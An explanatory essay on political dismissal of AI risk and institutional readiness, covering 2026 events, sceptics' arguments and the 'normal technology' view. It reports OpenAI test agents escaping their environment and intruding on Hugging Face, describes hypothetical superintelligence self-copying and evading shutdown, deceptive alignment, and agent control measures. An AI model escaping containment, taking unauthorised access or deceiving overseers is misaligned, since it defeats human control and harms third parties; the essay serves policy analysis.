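# Dismissing AI Risk and the Readiness of Institutions for Advanced AI

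## What it means to dismiss AI risk, and how the dispute arose

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm, combined with the size of that harm. The harm may come from misuse, such as a criminal using an AI model to write code for an attack on a hospital, from accidents, or from systems that act against their developers' intentions. To dismiss AI risk is to treat it as too small to act on. Some political leaders, investors and scholars do so. In September 2026 the President of the United States dismissed it publicly and repeatedly, in the same weeks that the heads of the largest AI companies asked for a slower pace. Critics reply that disbelief does not reduce the danger and leaves governments, courts, regulators and companies less able to handle it.

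### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions. For example, an agent asked about flights to Lisbon may buy a ticket rather than just list the flights as a chatbot would.

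Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it more loosely as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. Examples that meet the stricter definition are hypothetical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about a swarm of agents taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its victims cannot easily shut down.

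The closest real event to a loss of control took place between May and July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. People stopped them, so this was not loss of control in the strict sense. But Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that the event had combined, outside a laboratory, three conditions that researchers had long named as the ingredients of such a loss: a misaligned goal (one the system's makers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

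### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners commonly split a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the exposure is the people and buildings in the affected area, and the vulnerability is how easily those buildings fall. A mayor can't stop an earthquake, but can refuse permission to build on the fault line and require steel in the walls.

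For AI, the hazard is a system that can do harm, combined with something that directs it to do harm, such as a criminal's instruction or a goal the system picked up in training. Exposure is whatever the system can reach. Vulnerability is how badly the system could damage those things, which depends on ordinary problems such as old software and missing backups.

Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose that there is a 20% chance each year of a large AI-driven attack on hospitals, that 50 hospitals run the software under attack, and that one in ten of those would have to close its emergency room. The expected number of closures is 0.2 × 50 × 0.1, or one a year. A health ministry cannot change the 20% chance of an attack, but it can move half the hospitals to other software and make the rest keep tested backups, so that only one in twenty would have to close its emergency room.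 The expected number then falls to 0.2 × 25 × 0.05, or 0.25 a year, so the risk is three quarters lower even though the hazard is unchanged.

Most institutions, including courts, hospitals and bank supervisors, are like the ministry in that they do not train AI models. They can change how much an AI system can reach and how well things hold up when it does. The US government took this route in June 2026 with measures to reduce vulnerability. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump directed agencies to upgrade American systems for advanced AI. The order gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of those systems, and it also aims to harden both government and private computers against outside threats.

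The earthquake comparison fails in one respect, because people create the AI hazard. AI companies can act on it directly, and so can a government willing to regulate how they train and release models. Two of Bengio's three conditions, the goal and the capability, are part of the hazard, while the third, the environment, concerns exposure and vulnerability. The panel's immediate lesson from the Hugging Face case was about the environment, where somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

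### Three things that go by the name of dismissal

People use "dismissal" for three different acts, and an objection that works against one of them can miss the others entirely.

Someone may reject a claim after weighing the evidence for it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute, is a good example. It presents the case that highly capable AI could threaten human survival, judges this unlikely, and concludes that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, though they must eventually face the larger problem. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject a narrower claim, the UN panel's interpretation of the Hugging Face breach in its brief. They accept that the breach was serious enough to deserve a detailed analysis, but argue that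 the panel mistook a failure of corporate oversight for a technical mystery about models, and so drew attention away from ordinary corporate liability.

The way to object to this kind of dismissal is to dispute its evidence, and evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. In July 2025, Brookings relied on the premise that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. By September 2026, Amodei reported that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had become the main driver of much faster progress. A judgement that was reasonable on the 2025 evidence therefore needs to be reconsidered. The argument of Tucker and her co-authors does not depend on that premise, so the newer evidence does not undermine it.

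A person may also dismiss the claim by declining to examine it. The fault is then in how they reached their view, even if they turn out to be right, because they were right by luck. Amodei names two easy ways to dismiss the Hugging Face breach, which are that it injured nobody and cost little, and that it was one company's failure. The first is true, but he replies to the second that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Either observation could start an inquiry, but a person who uses it as a reason to stop looking is dismissing the risk in this sense.

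A leader can also direct institutions to act as if the risk were zero, for instance by telling a regulator to stop testing models or a security agency to disband the team that watches for AI-driven attacks. The objection is that such orders remove the people who might discover that the leader is wrong. A president who privately thinks the danger is tiny does no great harm while those people keep working. Because a small risk is still not zero, the objection applies even to a leader who has studied the evidence carefully.

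Public scorn is therefore weak evidence of what a government is doing. Trump signed the June order on hardening computer systems three months before he called the fears a hoax. Finding out whether an administration has dismissed a risk in the institutional sense requires looking at its instructions, budgets and staff.

### From the safety summits to Paris

Official interest in these dangers had already risen and fallen once. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments". Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments discussed the risks at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024.

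The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Policymakers there moved away from existential risks, the kind that threaten humanity's survival, and Brookings thought this "all to the good" for the time being, given the limited resources. Amodei took a different view in a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). He granted that the talk of doom in 2023 and 2024 had often sounded like religion or science fiction, but he complained that attention had then swung to AI's opportunities just as the real danger came closer.

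### September 2026

The Hugging Face breach revived discussion of AI risk. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, petitioned the US government to help pace the automation of AI development, and in early August the government set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that on Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving the industry after training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI.

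Others soon estimated the risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping models to their makers' intentions, put the chance above 10%. These are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, not measurements, but they showed that people within the field shared the alarm. On Thursday 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried about losing to China, over which he thought the United States had a lead of about a year.

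Amodei published his essay on Saturday morning, 12 September, with a plan to slow frontier AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed within an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI by 12:30 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by seven that evening. Late that night, 51 days before the midterm elections, David Sacks, the investor and podcaster who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies under regulation, or an election-season "psyop".

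The chief executives' motives are hard to judge. Altman had just postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing, citing safety work, which would be an expensive step if he were bluffing. Berkowitz, however, suggested that volunteering for restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Trump's replies hardened over two days. On Sunday, at his golf course in Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen", though The Times of Israel reports that he also allowed that "we could put guardrails". By Monday 14 September he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes a barrage of posts in which he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. The same day he phoned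 a technology conference in Los Angeles while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, was on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Most of his argument was about the people giving the warnings, not whether the warnings were right.

Trump made a different kind of argument at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres opened the session by calling for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. It is fair to ask about a forecaster's record, but Trump misstated this one. The 2018 UN report he had in mind said that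 the world was 12 years from breaching a temperature threshold, not that everyone would die. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticized both speakers. He thought Guterres had made the issue sound like a science-fiction film and Trump had treated it as nothing, when the useful debate is about which mechanisms actually give people control over powerful autonomous systems.

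Trump also announced in the speech that AI would be called "super intelligence". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He signed the executive order a week later, on 29 September (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), after a White House meeting at which technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Federal agencies must now use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt and the legal definition is unchanged, although Trump's science adviser has 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. Trump said he changed the name because "artificial" made the technology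 sound fake, and he cited a poll of his social media followers as evidence of public support.

The order is an odd example of dismissing AI risk, because it changed vocabulary but not agencies' duties, and it does not tell anyone to treat the risk as nil. But "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) gives the usual definition, machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field. US officials must now describe an ordinary chatbot with the word researchers reserve for the technology they fear, which will make it harder to write clearly about either. In October Trump declared that people who refused the new term were "THE ENEMY!"

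### Bill Gates and the two questions

*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026), a Reuters interview carried by The Straits Times, appeared on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. Reuters summarised the Microsoft co-founder as saying that no government in the world was ready for the changes AI would bring. His quoted words are a little milder. He doubted that any government was "nearly as deep on this as they have to be". His worries included jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions. Gates had until recently been an optimist about AI, and his foundation was about to commit at least $1 billion over two years to widening access to it, so his warning is hard to dismiss as hostility to the technology. However, he offered no measure of readiness, and his remark is the impression of someone who talks to many governments.

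Trump was speaking about the hazard and Gates about preparedness, meaning the ability, arranged in advance, to detect a harm, decide what to do, contain it and recover. If Trump is right, the unreadiness that Gates describes does little harm. Disbelief cannot lower the risk of an earthquake, but whether it can lower the risk from AI is less obvious, because people build AI and their beliefs affect how they build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

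The other question is whether institutions could cope if the risk is real. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. His complaint is that they are slow, which may be truer of legislatures than of a bank supervisor or a security agency that already has its powers and staff.

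## The case that the danger is exaggerated and acting on it is costly

Slow institutions are a problem only if AI poses a danger that requires quick action. People who doubt that it does, or who think acting would do more harm than good, rely on four main arguments: that slowing down would give China the lead, that alarms about new technology usually prove false, that nobody has shown how AI could wipe out humanity, and that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies and distracts from the harm they already do. Some people who make these arguments want governments to leave AI companies alone, while others want much stricter regulation.

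### The race with China

Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins" in posts on 14 September. According to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

David Sacks has made the same case in more detail. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June he put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. In September he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would still rely on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay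 for harm from a defective product, but opposes requiring companies to get the government's permission to release a model.

Together, these points make a serious case for product liability over an approval regime. An approval regime would delay every American model, including the harmless ones, while Chinese developers carried on. The world would still get the dangerous models, a little later and from a rival government. Product liability would delay nothing and still give companies a reason to be careful.

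This argument is about the drawbacks of acting, though, not the size of the danger. If companies might build a system that nobody can control, building it first is no advantage. A three-month delay would use up a third to a half of the lead that Sacks estimated, but only if China does not slow down too. The New Daily repeats a Reuters report that the two governments were planning a meeting of lower-level officials in mid-September to discuss the risks of AI. The plan suggests that both governments thought the subject worth discussing, though it is far from an agreement.

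Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it has a twentieth of the incentive to be careful that it should have. Liability works much better for a faulty product that injures a few hundred people, and the European Union's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

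Competition with China is also a weak argument against preparation, because testing a hospital's backups or training judges to recognise fabricated evidence does not slow down any AI laboratory. Trump himself made the same assumption in his June order on hardening computer systems.

### A record of false alarms

Thierer (2013) argues in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* that technopanics recur with each new medium, as they did with dime novels, comic books, films and video games. A technopanic is an "intense public, political, and academic response" to a new technology, especially one that young people use. Those who spread it engage in threat inflation, which means stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

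Thierer criticizes the usual argument for banning violent games, which assumes that children who play them will become violent. He writes that the evidence for this is in dispute and that a violent child's upbringing may matter more than the games. Children also react differently to the same game. Even if some games harm some children, he argues, a ban does not follow, because parents can restrict the games or discuss them with their children.

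His best example is Gmail. When Google launched it in 2004, some privacy advocates wanted to ban it because its software scanned messages to choose advertisements. Lawmakers did not act, users got used to the idea, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people had accounts. Had the advocates won, the public would have lost a useful free service and might never have known it. Thierer also worries about the boy who cried wolf, since people who have heard too many false warnings stop listening to true ones. (In the story, of course, the wolf does come.)

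In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) compare alarm about AI to earlier fears about technology. They point out that people panicked about electricity, and that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back a cheap source of energy for decades. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the century was out unless the world united under one government. The world did not unite, and humanity survived. They blame the press for much of the present alarm. An editor at The Guardian reported that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. They advise policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". They do not say that AI is harmless, and they accept that many of its critics argue reasonably.

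A record of false alarms is a good reason to start out sceptical, but how sceptical depends on which alarms the record includes. A list of panics leaves out the warnings that turned out to be right, such as those scientists gave about cigarettes in the 1950s. Russell's case is also less comforting than it looks, because governments spent decades trying to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections and hotlines, and nobody knows how the century would have gone without those efforts.

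A base rate also does not settle an individual case. Suppose, with invented figures, that one alarm in twenty proves right, and that something then happens that is five times as likely if the alarm is right as if it is wrong. AI agents breaking out of a test and into another company's computers might be such an event. The odds that the alarm is right move from 1:19 to 5:19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 21%. A sceptic can dispute the factor of five, but that requires arguments about AI itself rather than about past alarms such as the one over comic books.

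Thierer ranks the possible responses to a risky technology from prohibition, through anticipatory regulation and resiliency, to adaptation, which means learning to live with the risk by trial and error. He recommends adaptation for hammers, but he himself accepts that prohibition may be right for uranium because it could cause so much destruction. A history of panics cannot show whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or more like uranium. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to doubt the comparison with a hammer, which is that trial and error requires a second trial, and a superintelligent system may not allow one.

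Thierer's preferred response in most disputes is resiliency, which he distinguishes from plain adaptation because people actively prepare. It includes education, transparency and better tools, and is close to what advocates of preparedness want. A government that took his advice would avoid sweeping bans but would still act.

### The missing mechanism

A third group of sceptics asks how AI would cause extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues gave their answer in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in July 2023. Three of the four are academics in Montreal and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so they know the technology well.

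They first argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that intelligence was not the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian period, for example, plants probably helped cause a mass extinction by altering the atmosphere, even though many of the species that died out were surely more intelligent than plants.

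Richards and colleagues consider three ways AI could threaten people: competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing the climate. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. A superintelligent system would know this and want to keep them alive, at least until machines ran every mine, port, power station and chip factory. AI cannot hunt people unless someone gives it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how people choose to power it. Each route has what they call checkpoints, stages at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

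They grant that extinction by a rogue AI is "not an impossibility", and they do not want research on it to stop. But they conclude that it should not be a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war, because governments can pass only a limited number of laws each year.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the checkpoints are weaker than they look. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.) They argue that once a superintelligent system exists, it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. That leaves the checkpoint before such a system is built, when people would have to recognise a dangerous model in time and agree not to build it. Abilities have appeared in new models without warning, and no leading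 laboratory joined the pause in 2023.

This reply is only partly convincing. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, then infer that it would find a way round each obstacle. The definition already contains much of that conclusion. A system that steals a billion dollars still cannot make a chip without a factory and the people who run it, and the physical dependence that Richards and colleagues describe would probably take years to disappear.

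Their account of access has held up less well. They treated an AI system's reach as something that people grant, but in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. People did notice and stop the agents, though, which supports the checkpoint half of the argument.

Even if Richards and colleagues are right, their argument leaves most of AI risk unchanged, because they accept that misuse of ordinary AI could kill very large numbers of people. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines, far short of superintelligence, and easily repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Relying on checkpoints also requires prepared institutions, because someone has to track how far factories can run without people and what weapons systems can do on their own, and has to have the authority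 to call a halt.

### The charge that catastrophe is good for business

The remaining argument comes mostly from people who distrust AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about enormous future dangers to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He says this also lets them suggest that only the people who build such powerful systems can control them. He contrasts this new method with the one American cigarette executives chose in December 1953, when they decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them.

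As evidence, he cites the moratorium that Musk and other executives called for in March 2023 and then ignored. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, adopted the language of existential risk and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

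The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI firms have a financial motive for repeatedly announcing that artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person across most tasks, is months or weeks away. These announcements are central to how the firms attract investment.

The linguist Emily Bender goes further and rejects a framing that boosters and doomers share, in which AI is a single, inevitable and immensely powerful thing. *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026) answers an AI executive who had complained that "denial" would make it harder to prepare. Bender replies that critics like her are not in denial. They reject the shared framing and want attention on the harm companies do in making and selling particular products.

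She wants to regulate data and labour in ways that "bring these companies to heel". Kayser-Bril regrets the weakening of the AI Act. Sacks also thinks the alarm is artificial, but he fears too much regulation. According to Basu, Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. The two camps also borrow from each other. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Bender with approval in a paper that warns against stringent rules.

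Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think talk of extinction produces too much regulation, and they count nearly 600 AI bills in American state legislatures by April 2024. Kayser-Bril thinks it produced too little in Europe. They cannot both be right about the same place, and California fits neither view very well. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 its governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current harms and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

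It would also be unfair to say that all of these critics dismiss AI risk. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take both current and long-term risks seriously. They argue that extreme talk of superintelligence makes for bad governance.

### Does the talk distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* examines from a philosopher's point of view. The editors assumed that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other. Researchers can test this assumption, at least for individuals.

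*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

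The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February study and 0.25 in the June one. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and a statistically uncertain 0.12 in June, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. In all groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

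One result in the May study did suggest that existential headlines distract from immediate harms. People who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). It did not reappear in the larger June study, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Together, the studies suggest no consistent distraction, which is slightly weaker than the claim in the paper's title. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

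The experiments also have limits that better statistics would not remove. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news, and the participants came from an online panel that was balanced for ideology and gender but not necessarily typical in other ways. More importantly, a person can be very worried about both dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. Critics such as Kayser-Bril are mainly worried about how institutions make that choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individual worry from institutional attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

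The evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that as talk of extinction spread, public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew and organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show what would have happened without talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril's sequence of events has the same weakness. Von der Leyen spoke about extinction and later favoured a weaker law, but industry lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States could have produced the same result.

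### What a motive can show

If the critics are right that AI executives talk about catastrophe to impress investors, the executives' warnings are weak evidence, because they would give them whether or not the danger was real. That is a reason to ignore the warnings and rely on other evidence, not to conclude that there is no danger. Someone who sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate the number of burglars, but that isn't evidence of how many there are.

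*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that researchers with nothing to sell were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's companies existed. Sam Altman also did not always raise the risk of extinction. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but when he testified to Congress in 2023 he left this out and spoke of privacy, disinformation and jobs. If he had been using extinction to distract legislators from present harms, he would have emphasized it there. But he signed the statement on extinction risk that same month, so his record does not fit any simple theory.

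People who warn about AI can have interests even if they have no company to promote. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had put nearly half a billion dollars into training people to work on rogue AI, and some of those people would need new jobs if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The sceptics have interests too. Jensen Huang sells AI chips, Sacks is a technology investor, and Agüera y Arcas works for Google. Motive alone is not enough to refute a claim, since people on both sides have something to gain.

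A speaker's motives matter much more when they propose a remedy than when they warn of a danger, because outsiders can check the claim that a technology could kill people. A company that asks to be put in charge of that technology deserves the suspicion that Kayser-Bril and Sacks both show. Suspicion of regulatory capture is a reason to object to particular rules, and a person can reject a company's plan on those grounds while still accepting its warning.

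### What would have to be true

Dismissing AI risk as a whole is justified only if the chance of extinction is low and existing laws, courts and security staff can handle the harm from misuse and accidents. Trump and Sacks say they can. Richards and colleagues and Bender want more done about manipulation, surveillance and labour, so their arguments cannot support dismissing AI risk as a whole.

The case for ignoring AI risk today also depends on people finding out early enough to respond if AI becomes more dangerous. They might, if progress is gradual, small failures come well before large ones, and companies report them promptly. But someone would still have to keep looking for the risk.

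Finally, the drawbacks of every available measure would have to outweigh its benefits. This is quite possible for a long halt to AI development, and the China argument is a substantial reason to think so. It is much less plausible for tested backups, up-to-date software or a few technical experts on a regulator's staff. These would be worth having against ordinary criminals and power cuts even if every warning about AI turned out to be wrong.

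## The case that AI is a normal technology that institutions can absorb

People can take the dangers of AI seriously and still expect to handle them much as governments handled cars, aircraft and electricity. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects, a point many people have missed when reading the title. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference speech from July, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

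Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss AI risk. They expect AI to deepen inequality, destroy many jobs in particular occupations, weaken the free press and make mass surveillance easier. They also accept that accidents and misuse could be catastrophic. They call speculative the danger that an advanced system causes a catastrophe by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. They want safety regulation, reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, which is much more than Sacks wants.

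### Why adoption may take decades

The argument starts by separating four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, people start to use those products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in a World Bank presentation that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, people making simple apps for themselves are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would come last. A method can improve greatly in a few months, but working habits, contracts and laws change much more slowly.

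Factories' gains from electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Owners who switched to electric power saved little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and then they had to hire and train workers differently.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because engineers had to make each round of driving safe before attempting a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

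One example in "AI as Normal Technology" is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who has not yet spotted the illness. These failures show why hospitals should be slow to adopt such tools, but the hospitals in this example had already adopted one.

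The essay also distinguishes between trying AI and depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that workers were about 25% more productive while using AI. The overall gain was small because they used it for so few hours, and it could grow quickly if they left AI agents running all day.

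If adoption takes decades, institutions will have time to see early failures and respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. But institutions may not use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators were slow to act on social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product than it is in a car crash.

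### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. This distinction gives *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, its title. On their account, a loss of control has two steps. A capable system gains power, then acts against people's interests. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to think the first step is unstoppable, so they work on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what any system can reach.

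Engineers already have many ways to control an AI agent. They can give it access only to the files it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, and add a switch that stops it when it crosses a set limit. Having a person approve every action is a poor substitute, because the person soon approves everything without looking.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences against misuse outside the model too. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the email.

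Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to give AI systems responsibility gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of a system that takes its orders too literally, but a weak one to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Such a system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and correctly point out that developers can examine a model's internals, but the two sides disagree about whether developers can examine them well enough.

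Their remaining reason for optimism is that caution can be good for business. They compare four self-driving car companies and find that Waymo, the most careful, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample. Crashes in their industry are also widely publicized, so carelessness hurts sales more than it would in most industries.

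### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of expected damage from AI catastrophes. An insurer can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has such records or rules for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

They compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. The risk from AI might likewise turn out to be zero, so they want governments to make learning more about it a main policy goal, by funding research and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. The comparison is weak because astronomers had seven years to watch YR4 approach, whereas nobody can observe an AI system before it exists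 or know when that might be.

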